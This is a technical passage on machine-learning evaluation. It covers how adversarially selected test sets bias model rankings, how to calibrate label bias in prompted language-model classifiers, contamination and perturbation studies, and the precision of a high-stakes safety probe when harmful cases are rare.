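A model's errors depend partly on chance, since another copy trained on the same data would make different ones. Suppose a test builder has 1,000 candidate examples, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are hard. Any trained copy of a classifier has a 95% chance of getting each ordinary example right and a 40% chance for each hard one. One trained copy, A, therefore scores about 89.5%, with 45 errors on ordinary examples and 60 on hard ones.

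The builder keeps only the 105 examples that copy A got wrong, 45 easy and 60 hard, so copy A scores 0%. Copy B, which is equally accurate but makes its errors independently, gets 95% of the easy examples and 40% of the hard ones right, or 64% overall. Copy B's drop from 89.5% to 64% reflects greater difficulty, because hard examples make up 57% of the set instead of 10%. The 64-point gap between the two copies comes only from choosing the examples by copy A's mistakes. One version of Adversarial SQuAD has a similar effect because it chooses the most damaging of several distracting sentences for each model.

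Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary model ten times with new random seeds to measure how much its failures depended on the seed. The original models had exact-match scores of 0% on the questions selected to defeat them. The retrained copies averaged 10.7% for BiDAF, 15.7% for RoBERTa and 19.7% for BERT. RoBERTa scored 86.9% on ordinary SQuAD questions, so most of its failures on the adversarial questions did not depend on the seed.

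A model with different pretraining can score much higher than the model that the test set was selected to defeat. BERT was the adversary model in round 1 of ANLI and scored 0%, while RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same two NLI collections, scored 47.6%. In round 2, RoBERTa was the adversary model and scored 19.3%, while BERT scored 32.6%, which is about chance. Someone comparing the two models on round 2 alone would have chosen BERT, although it was more than 4 points worse than RoBERTa on the ordinary examples in MNLI.

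#### Changed label proportions

Selection also favours whichever label the adversary model misses most often. If P(y) is a label's share of the candidates and r(y) is the adversary model's recall on it, the label's share of the selected set is

Q(y) = P(y)[1 − r(y)] / Σ_k P(k)[1 − r(k)].

If the adversary model correctly classifies 80% of the positives and 95% of the negatives in a balanced pool, it misclassifies four times as many positives as negatives. A test set made up of those errors is 80% positive, so a program that always answers "positive" scores 80% on it.

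This seems to have happened when Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, since they report that many more neutral examples than contradictions remained. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem in ANLI's test sets by including equal numbers of each label. ANLI's training data, which also contains examples the adversary model got right, is 42% neutral and 26% contradiction.

### Eighteen adversary models compared

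In *WinoGrande* and the SNLI experiments, the filter changed both the training and test data. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, isolated the effect of filtering the test data. They trained AFLite's linear classifiers only on training examples, then removed every evaluation example whose predictability score reached the threshold. The models under test trained on unfiltered data.

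The researchers used each of 18 pretrained language models both as an adversary model and as a model under test. They did this on each of four datasets, MNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

Stronger adversary models generally produced harder sets. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set. On the subset filtered with the strongest adversary model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The multiple-choice sets became harder too, but most models stayed far above chance.

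The models ranked differently depending on which adversary model was used to filter the test set, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that this may be partly noise, since most of the models scored between 35% and 45%. If 1,000 examples remained after filtering, the 95% interval for a score of 40% would extend 3 points either way, enough to reorder many of the 18 models. Even if noise explains some of the changes, the filtered set is still unreliable for ranking the models.

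Noise is less likely to explain the penalty on related models. Models tested on a set filtered with the same pretrained model usually fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The researchers had fine-tuned the tested model separately from the adversary model, so the two shared their pretraining but not the randomness of a single fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning a model again with a new seed is therefore not enough to avoid the penalty.

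Filtering also selected examples on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each evaluation example in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree on the label. Agreement on the surviving examples was lower when the adversary model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. On examples where only three of the five annotators chose the official label, a typical annotator would score about 60%, so a model's error on one of them is weak evidence about its ability.

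Their smaller comparison of test sets written to fool a model had similar results. After training on SNLI and MNLI, about half of the models did no better than chance on round 1 of ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better than chance, and RoBERTa, the adversary model, did clearly worse than chance. Results on AdversarialQA were less extreme. Almost every model scored above 20 F1, but scores again fell as the adversary models became stronger. Only two of the tested models had served as adversary models in either collection, so the evidence that these sets penalize their own adversary models more than other models is weaker than it is for filtered sets.

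### Arguments for and against adversarial sets

One argument for adversarial test sets is that ordinary ones become too easy to distinguish between strong models. RoBERTa already scores higher on SNLI than an individual annotator does, so SNLI is of little use for comparing better models. Filtering can also remove examples that a shortcut solves. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on artificial data with added features that revealed most of the labels. After filtering, the accuracy of a linear classifier that relied on these features fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, while that of a more flexible classifier that could learn the real pattern fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

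Errors on an adversarial set can also reveal faults that many models share. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the photograph collection ImageNet-A by discarding images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and then choosing clear ones by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2%, and people scored about 90%. The researchers traced some errors to misleading backgrounds. For example, networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

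That 2% applies to a small and unusual group of images. The filter rejected 89% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded, and they selected 80 of the rest. ImageNet-A is also about 50 times as far from ImageNet's validation images as ImageNet's own test images are, by a standard measure of distance between image collections. ImageNet-A is good evidence that the faults exist, but not of how often they matter in ordinary use.

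Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a model can do well on an adversarial set by being different from the adversary model instead of better. In the extreme case, the adversary model gets every answer wrong on a two-label test, and a model that reversed those answers would score 100%. Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering can remove whole skills from the test if the adversary model has mastered them, so a new model could lack those skills without scoring lower.

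Nie and colleagues used a new adversary model in every round, which makes it harder for a classifier to benefit from being unlike any one adversary. Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against a model were more varied than ordinary SQuAD questions and used more paraphrase and background knowledge. Bowman and Dahl expect adversarial selection to make a set less diverse, and this finding answers that concern better for written sets than for filtered ones. For contested examples, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels and comparing a model's predictions with the full distribution of those labels.

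Bowman and Dahl prefer larger and more carefully labelled ordinary test sets. They concede that these are expensive, because detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They also see a place for competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. ANLI's records roughly illustrate this kind of measurement. Writers produced a confirmed error in 18.3% of examples in round 1 and in 8.1% in round 2, although the later writers had more tries for each passage.

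### Recent benchmarks

Test-set builders still select examples that models get wrong, and some now measure the side effects. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked linguists to write sentences in 30 languages whose grammaticality language models would misjudge. A sentence qualified if it fooled at least two of five models. The researchers kept each company's flagship model off the panel, balanced the labels and chose mainly the sentences that fooled the most models. The best of 53 models reached a Matthews correlation of only 0.36.

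To estimate the panel's influence, Burkert and colleagues rescored each model family on sentences whose selection had not depended on that family. Relative to other models, Meta's gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. The penalty from selection also affected xAI's newer Grok models, although the panel included only an older one. Google's models gained 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, even though the panel included a model from each company, so the penalty varies widely between families.

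The linguists' testing program used settings that made each model's answers nearly repeatable, which Burkert and colleagues cite as evidence that a sentence's status was stable. But repeatability doesn't rule out selection on chance errors, because a model can consistently make an accidental mistake that a differently trained model would not.

*DRBENCHER* (2026) estimates more directly how much the selection of test questions depends on the choice of adversary model. It filtered automatically generated research questions for difficulty with one language model, then repeated the filtering with a weaker one. Only 78.8% of the questions that passed the first filter also passed the second. If the models differed only in strength, the weaker one should have found almost all of those questions hard.

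Selection can also raise scores. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refuse to answer, which could make those families look safer. *JMedEthicBench* reports that only two of the five scored clearly higher than models not used in the filtering, and that both were already known for strong safety. This is some evidence against a large, uniform bias, but there were only three outside models, and a family's real safety is hard to separate from its advantage in the selection.

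### Safeguards

Several unrelated adversary models are better than one. In the example with 1,000 candidates, keeping only those that two independent copies both miss leaves about 38, of which 36 are hard. A third copy would score 43% on these, compared with 64% on the set chosen by one copy, because a smaller share of them were missed by chance. Real copies make some independent errors but also share weaknesses, so it helps to choose adversary models with different designs and pretraining.

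The reported score should come from a model unrelated to the adversary models used to select the test set. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary models to measure how hard the set is, and their results and those from *M-GATE* suggest also excluding models closely related to them. Retraining an adversary model with a different seed is still useful as a separate check, because the new copy's score shows how many of the original errors depended on the seed.

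People should check every selected example without knowing which models it defeated. This matters more as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. In ANLI, checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and only 49% in rounds 2 and 3. *M-GATE* paid its linguists only for sentences that fooled the panel, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. Their colleagues rejected about one in six. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, reviewed all 1,013 questions that at most half of its four screening models had answered correctly. It treated the 147 that every model missed as possibly ambiguous or invalid, not just hard.

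The report should give label counts from before and after selection. If selection changes the proportions, the builder can draw equal numbers of each label from the selected examples, as in ANLI and *M-GATE*. Balancing does not remove other clues, so a partial-input baseline is still necessary. On round 2 of ANLI, RoBERTa scored 48.9% with both the passage and the hypothesis, and 46.3% when trained and tested on the hypothesis alone.

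Finally, the builder should set aside a random sample of the candidates before any selection and have people check it in the same way. This control sample divides the performance gap into two parts:

performance gap = [original accuracy − control accuracy] + [control accuracy − selected accuracy].

The first part of the drop in accuracy comes from differences between the candidates and the original test set, such as new topics or labelling rules, and the second comes from selection. If copy A in the example scored 92% on its original test set, the first part would be 2.5 points and the second 89.5. Since copy B scored 64%, about 26 points of the second part would come from harder examples and 64 from selection on copy A's own errors. Recovering the original score from difficulty bins is less reliable here because selection also changes which examples each bin contains.

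For written sets, the control examples should come from people who are not trying to defeat a model, since even failed attempts to defeat it would be aimed at its weaknesses. Burkert and colleagues note that scores on *M-GATE* reflect each language's most difficult sentences, so a near-chance score is a poor guide to how well a model judges ordinary grammar.

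## Classifiers built on large language models

Most of the procedures described so far compare a diagnostic set with the classifier's training data. This is often impossible when the classifier is built on a large language model. The developer may keep the training data secret, and a collection that covers much of the public internet is too broad to describe as a single distribution P, so "in distribution" has no clear meaning. The training data may also have included the test questions and their answers.

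An evaluator can still use a reference set, such as the MNLI test set, in place of the original test set. The performance gap is then a difference between two test sets, and nobody outside the company that trained the model may know which is closer to the training data. It is worth checking how much of the gap comes from the prompt before looking for other causes.

### How a prompt favours some labels

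A prompted classifier is a language model that receives an instruction, usually a few labelled examples, and the input to label. Its answer is the label word with the highest probability. It has no task-specific training set whose label proportions could bias its answers, but the prompt can bias them in much the same way.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the order of examples in a prompt could greatly affect the accuracy of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On film-review sentences, reordering four examples could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were common among the examples, and even more towards the most recent label. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were negative. It was also biased towards label words that are common in ordinary text. On a set with 14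 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

#### Contextual calibration

To measure the leaning, Zhao and colleagues replaced the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A". With one negative example followed by a positive one, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Their correction, contextual calibration, is

q = softmax(Wp + b),

where p lists the label probabilities for the real input, W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf(y), p_cf(y) is the probability of label y for the content-free input, and b is zero. In practice, the answer is the label with the largest ratio p(y)/p_cf(y).

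Suppose GPT-3 gives a review a 58% probability of being positive. Dividing by the content-free probabilities gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. It works like prior correction, with the content-free probabilities in place of the training proportions and equal proportions as the target. Because it uses no labels from the diagnostic set, it gives the classifier no information about which answer is common there.

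With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% on news topics and from 45.2% to 60.7% on CB, a small entailment set. On film reviews, where accuracy was already 93.6%, it added less than a percentage point. The choice of content-free text also matters. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free text was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities from three such inputs.

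#### Evidence from recent models

Newer models can still be strongly biased toward one label. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. The prompts contained equal numbers of examples for each label, in alternating order. With eight examples labelled "positive" or "negative", four of the five models answered "positive" 88 to 91% of the time on a balanced test set. When the label words were "circle" and "square", all five always answered "circle".

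The choice of label words can determine whether a safety classifier works at all. Qwen3.5 labeled every sentence "unsafe" when the options were "safe" and "unsafe", but when they were "clean" and "toxic", it labeled 46% of sentences "clean". On a balanced set, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Guo and Yuan therefore recommend inspecting the log-odds between the two label words. Class recalls of 100% and 0% would also reveal the problem, and calculating them requires only the classifier's answers.

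Contextual calibration restored balance in only 16 of 45 conditions with such one-sided answers. A later method, batch calibration, restored it in all 45 and recovered accuracy in 36. It subtracts the average log-odds of the whole test batch from the log-odds of each input, so it measures the model's bias on real inputs instead of "N/A". The method suits these batches because they had equal numbers of each label. In a batch with 90% positives, the average would include real evidence for "positive", and subtracting it would turn some correct answers into errors.

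Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, are more optimistic about modern models. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. On a set of science exam questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When they had another language model judge the written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Human annotators found that for 73% of sampled questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates.

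The two sets of results are compatible because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format, whereas Guo and Yuan varied the label words and the order of the labelled examples. Guo and Yuan also found the leanings in written answers, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation. Neither paper tests the largest current models, so it is safer to measure the leaning than to assume it is gone. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the evaluator can count the model's answers to content-free inputs with the examples in several orders.

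*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can favour a label because of its length, and extends calibration to labels made of several tokens. If the system picks new prompt examples for every input, the model's bias towards particular labels changes each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that re-estimating this bias for each input can take too much computation.

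### Test questions the model may have seen

Once the prompt is fixed, the remaining gap may reflect contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) checks which medical exam questions twelve models can reconstruct. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on those they could reconstruct. If a model could reconstruct 60% of a reference set and none of a diagnostic set, a difference of that size would add about 4.4 points to the gap.

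The 7.4 points may overstate the benefit of memory, because questions with standard wording may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Memory doesn't seem to explain why larger models do better. Among questions that a larger model answered correctly and a smaller model from the same company did not, the share that the larger model could reconstruct was 6.5 points lower than usual.

How much a model gains from exposure to test questions depends on the kind of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. On the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, it scored 74.0% whether it had trained on the test problems or on the separate training problems. With supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, it scored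 64.2% after training on the test problems and 42.0% after training on the separate problems. Both scores are below the model's 68.8% before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning also did damage.

### Varying familiarity and difficulty separately

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can still change one property of a question at a time. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Mathematically trained annotators wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem. The original method still solves the simple version, where often only the numbers change, but fails on the hard version.

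In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a table, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and each must sit next to the previous presenter. The answer is 1/36, because the second presenter must sit between the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in only 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of its wrong answers it reduced the problem to the original one.

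Such pairs split the gap between the original and hard versions:

gap = [original accuracy − simple-edit accuracy] + [simple-edit accuracy − hard-edit accuracy].

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −0.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 5.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 21.5 |
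| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 13.6 | 1.8 |

The first drop measures how much the model relied on the familiar version. For MetaMath, this drop is most of the gap, and comparing problems from MATH's training and test sets confirms this reading. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After the simple edit, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. Its small second drop means little because it was already solving few problems after the simple edit.

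The second drop has two causes: the hard versions need more mathematics, and they can also lead a model to wrongly apply a memorised method. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorised methods (95% interval about 22 to 61%). They also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped with simple edits, but with hard edits it hurt about as often as it helped. A nearly identical example in the prompt can therefore make a model seem less able than it is.

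#### Easy and hard twins

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, varied difficulty and wording together in programming tasks. Each of their 12 families pairs an easy problem with a hard twin. For example, a fast algorithm can tell whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that neighbours differ, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for three colours. Twelve models averaged 63.8% on the easy twins and 35.4% on the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4% and 68.4%.

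The researchers also had a language model rewrite the problems to remove textbook wording, while automatic checks verified that the answer and the type of problem stayed the same. In their before-and-after comparison, rewriting lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on the easy twins and 19.5 on the hard ones. The difference between the twins shrank from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Relative to an easy twin in its original wording, the changes in accuracy were:

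| Wording | Easy twin | Hard twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −24.6 |
| Rewritten | −29.6 | −44.1 |

As with label proportions, the split depends on which factor changes first. If difficulty changes first, it accounts for 24.6 of the 44.1 points and wording for 19.5. If wording changes first, it accounts for 29.6 points and difficulty for 14.5.

"Wording" here reflects more than familiarity. The rewriting continued until a panel of four models failed or the program reached its limit, so it selected for statements that models fail on. The panel included a model closely related to one of the tested models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The resulting statements average 378 words, and long statements can be harder to follow even for someone who has never seen the original.

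#### Faulty rewrites

When a rewritten problem has a wrong reference answer, a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong and can look as if it had relied on memory of the original. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three earlier automatic methods and found that only 80 to 87% of their rewritten MATH problems had a correct reference answer, so a perfect solver would appear to lose 13 to 20 points. *RePro* keeps only rewrites whose answers have a computer-checked proof. It produced one for 59% of the MATH problems, and these are probably easier than average, so a fair comparison uses only the originals of those same problems.

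Even a correct rewrite of a test item can change its difficulty, so difficulty needs to be checked separately. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asks models to predict the output of programs. Rewriting the programs without changing their logic lowered the accuracy of all seven models, by 3.0 to 8.8 points. The paper concludes that every model relies partly on memory, but some of the rewritten programs may be harder to read. Rewrites can also fail to make a problem harder. *HARDEN* (2026), which includes an NLI task about contracts, found that simple prompting mostly added length or legal phrasing and left the decisive clause as easy to find as before. Testing a small group of people on both versions can show whether the difficulty has stayed the same.

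#### Distance from known training data

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model knows what data that stage used, even if the pretraining data is secret. Chen and colleagues used this to grade test problems by familiarity. They converted 44,785 problems into embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained two models by reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each group further from that centre than the last. The table shows how many points each model's accuracy changed after this training.

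| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Measuring each change against the untrained model removes much of the effect of difficulty, because both versions are tested on the same problems. Some effect remains, since very hard problems leave little room for improvement. The steady decline is more convincing than the losses at the far end, where 2.5 points are only two problems out of 80. Distance also depends on the program that produces the embeddings, so it helps to repeat the test with a second program.

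In another test, Chen and colleagues created concept shift by replacing a mathematical rule with an invented one, such as a new order of operations, and stating the new rule in the question. The larger model's accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. Reviewers judged about 5% of a sample unsolvable, too few to explain a loss of 34 points.

### Safety classifiers and rare positives

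Safety classifiers identify dangerous requests or conversations. Real examples can be scarce, so a developer may train on artificial text and test on a balanced set. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually detailed measurements of how such a classifier performs on other data. The classifier is a probe that uses the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

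GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled all the data. The probe's AUC was above 0.99 on artificial test conversations and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets. In the table, KL divergence compares each dataset's word frequencies with those of the training data, and perplexity measures how unpredictable the text was to Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows how often human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

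| Test data | Mean length (tokens) | KL divergence | Perplexity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial conversations | 99 | 0.02 | 10.4 | – |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (chat) | 276 | 1.77 | 6.3 | 89% |
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 785 | 1.76 | 8.3 | 93% |
| MTS Dialog (doctor and patient) | 328 | 2.50 | 6.0 | 84% |
| ToolACE (software tools) | 804 | 2.11 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Mental Health (social media) | 170 | 1.81 | 13.2 | 92% |
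| Aya Redteaming (harmful requests) | 23 | 0.82 | 15.0 | 75% |

These distances don't predict the loss well. Aya's word frequencies are the closest to the training data's, yet the probe's AUC was lower on Aya (0.90) than on HH-RLHF (0.95). Doubtful labels are a likely reason, since human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels least often on Aya, although they reviewed only 20 examples per dataset. On Mental Health, the probe raised false alarms on short posts without context. In ToolACE, the stakes sometimes depended on how a company would use the answer, which wasn't clear from the conversation.

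The artificial data was also partly too easy to classify. A classifier that used only word counts got 88.9% of the training labels right, helped by words such as "crisis" and "emergency". The probe had a similar weakness. It rated a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed "emergency".

#### Ranking and thresholds

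The probe's average AUC was 0.916, but its results are less impressive at the fixed threshold a working monitor needs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The probe's probabilities were also mostly too low on the outside data, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss high-stakes conversations that the probe ranks correctly. AUC is better for checking whether the probe still detects the concept on new data, but recall at a stated false-positive rate is better for deciding whether to use it.

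The balanced test sets hide a further problem. If π is the share of harmful conversations, R is the recall on them and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

Suppose R stays at 43% and F at 1%, so that recall on harmless conversations is 99%. Among 100,000 conversations:

| Share harmful | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,500 | 500 | 97.7% |
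| 10% | 4,300 | 900 | 82.7% |
| 1% | 430 | 990 | 30.3% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 999 | 4.1% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, with a balanced accuracy of 71%. To reach 50% precision when 0.1% of conversations are harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.043%, or one in 2,300. Balanced test sets are too small to verify such a rate. The MTS Dialog test set has only 43 low-stakes examples, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.3%. A large sample of ordinary traffic is more useful, because nearly all of it is harmless and reviewers need to read only the conversations the classifier flags.

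Real traffic is probably harder than these test sets too, because McKenzie and colleagues left out conversations whose stakes were ambiguous. They recommend the probe as a first filter that takes little compute, with a larger model checking some of the cases. A false-positive rate of 20 to 40% may be acceptable at that stage, and recall is much higher at those rates. Further training on 32 conversations from the target setting also improved the probe noticeably. However, half the conversations in these samples were high-stakes, so using this method where harmful cases are rare requires finding 16 of them first.

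### Which earlier procedures still work

Without the training data, an evaluator can still do most of the earlier checks, but some of them answer a narrower question.

| Procedure | Use without the training data |
|---|---|
| Reading and counting labels | Works unchanged for the test sets. |
| Splitting the gap by label proportions | Works for any two labelled sets. |
| Correcting for label proportions | Needs an estimate of the prompt's leaning in place of the training proportions. |
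| Reweighting with a domain classifier | Separates inputs that the two test sets share from those they don't. It can't show which inputs the model knows. |
| Inoculation | Works if the evaluator can fine-tune the model. Examples in the prompt are a weaker substitute. |
| Proving that the training data was sufficient | Impossible. |
| Training a comparison model on target data | Works with open models, but both models keep what they learned in pretraining. |
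| Comparing at equal difficulty | Works with human scores. Scores from other language models may reflect similar gaps in training data. |
| Control sample for an adversarial set | Works unchanged. |

Label proportions can in principle still be estimated from unlabelled traffic, but when positives are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the probe's true-positive rate is 43% on both the reference set and real traffic, but its false-positive rate is 1% on the reference set and 1.1% on real traffic. If 0.1% of real traffic is harmful, the probe flags about 1.14% of conversations, and the confusion-matrix formula gives (0.0114 − 0.01)/(0.43 − 0.01), or about 0.34%, which is more than three times the true share.
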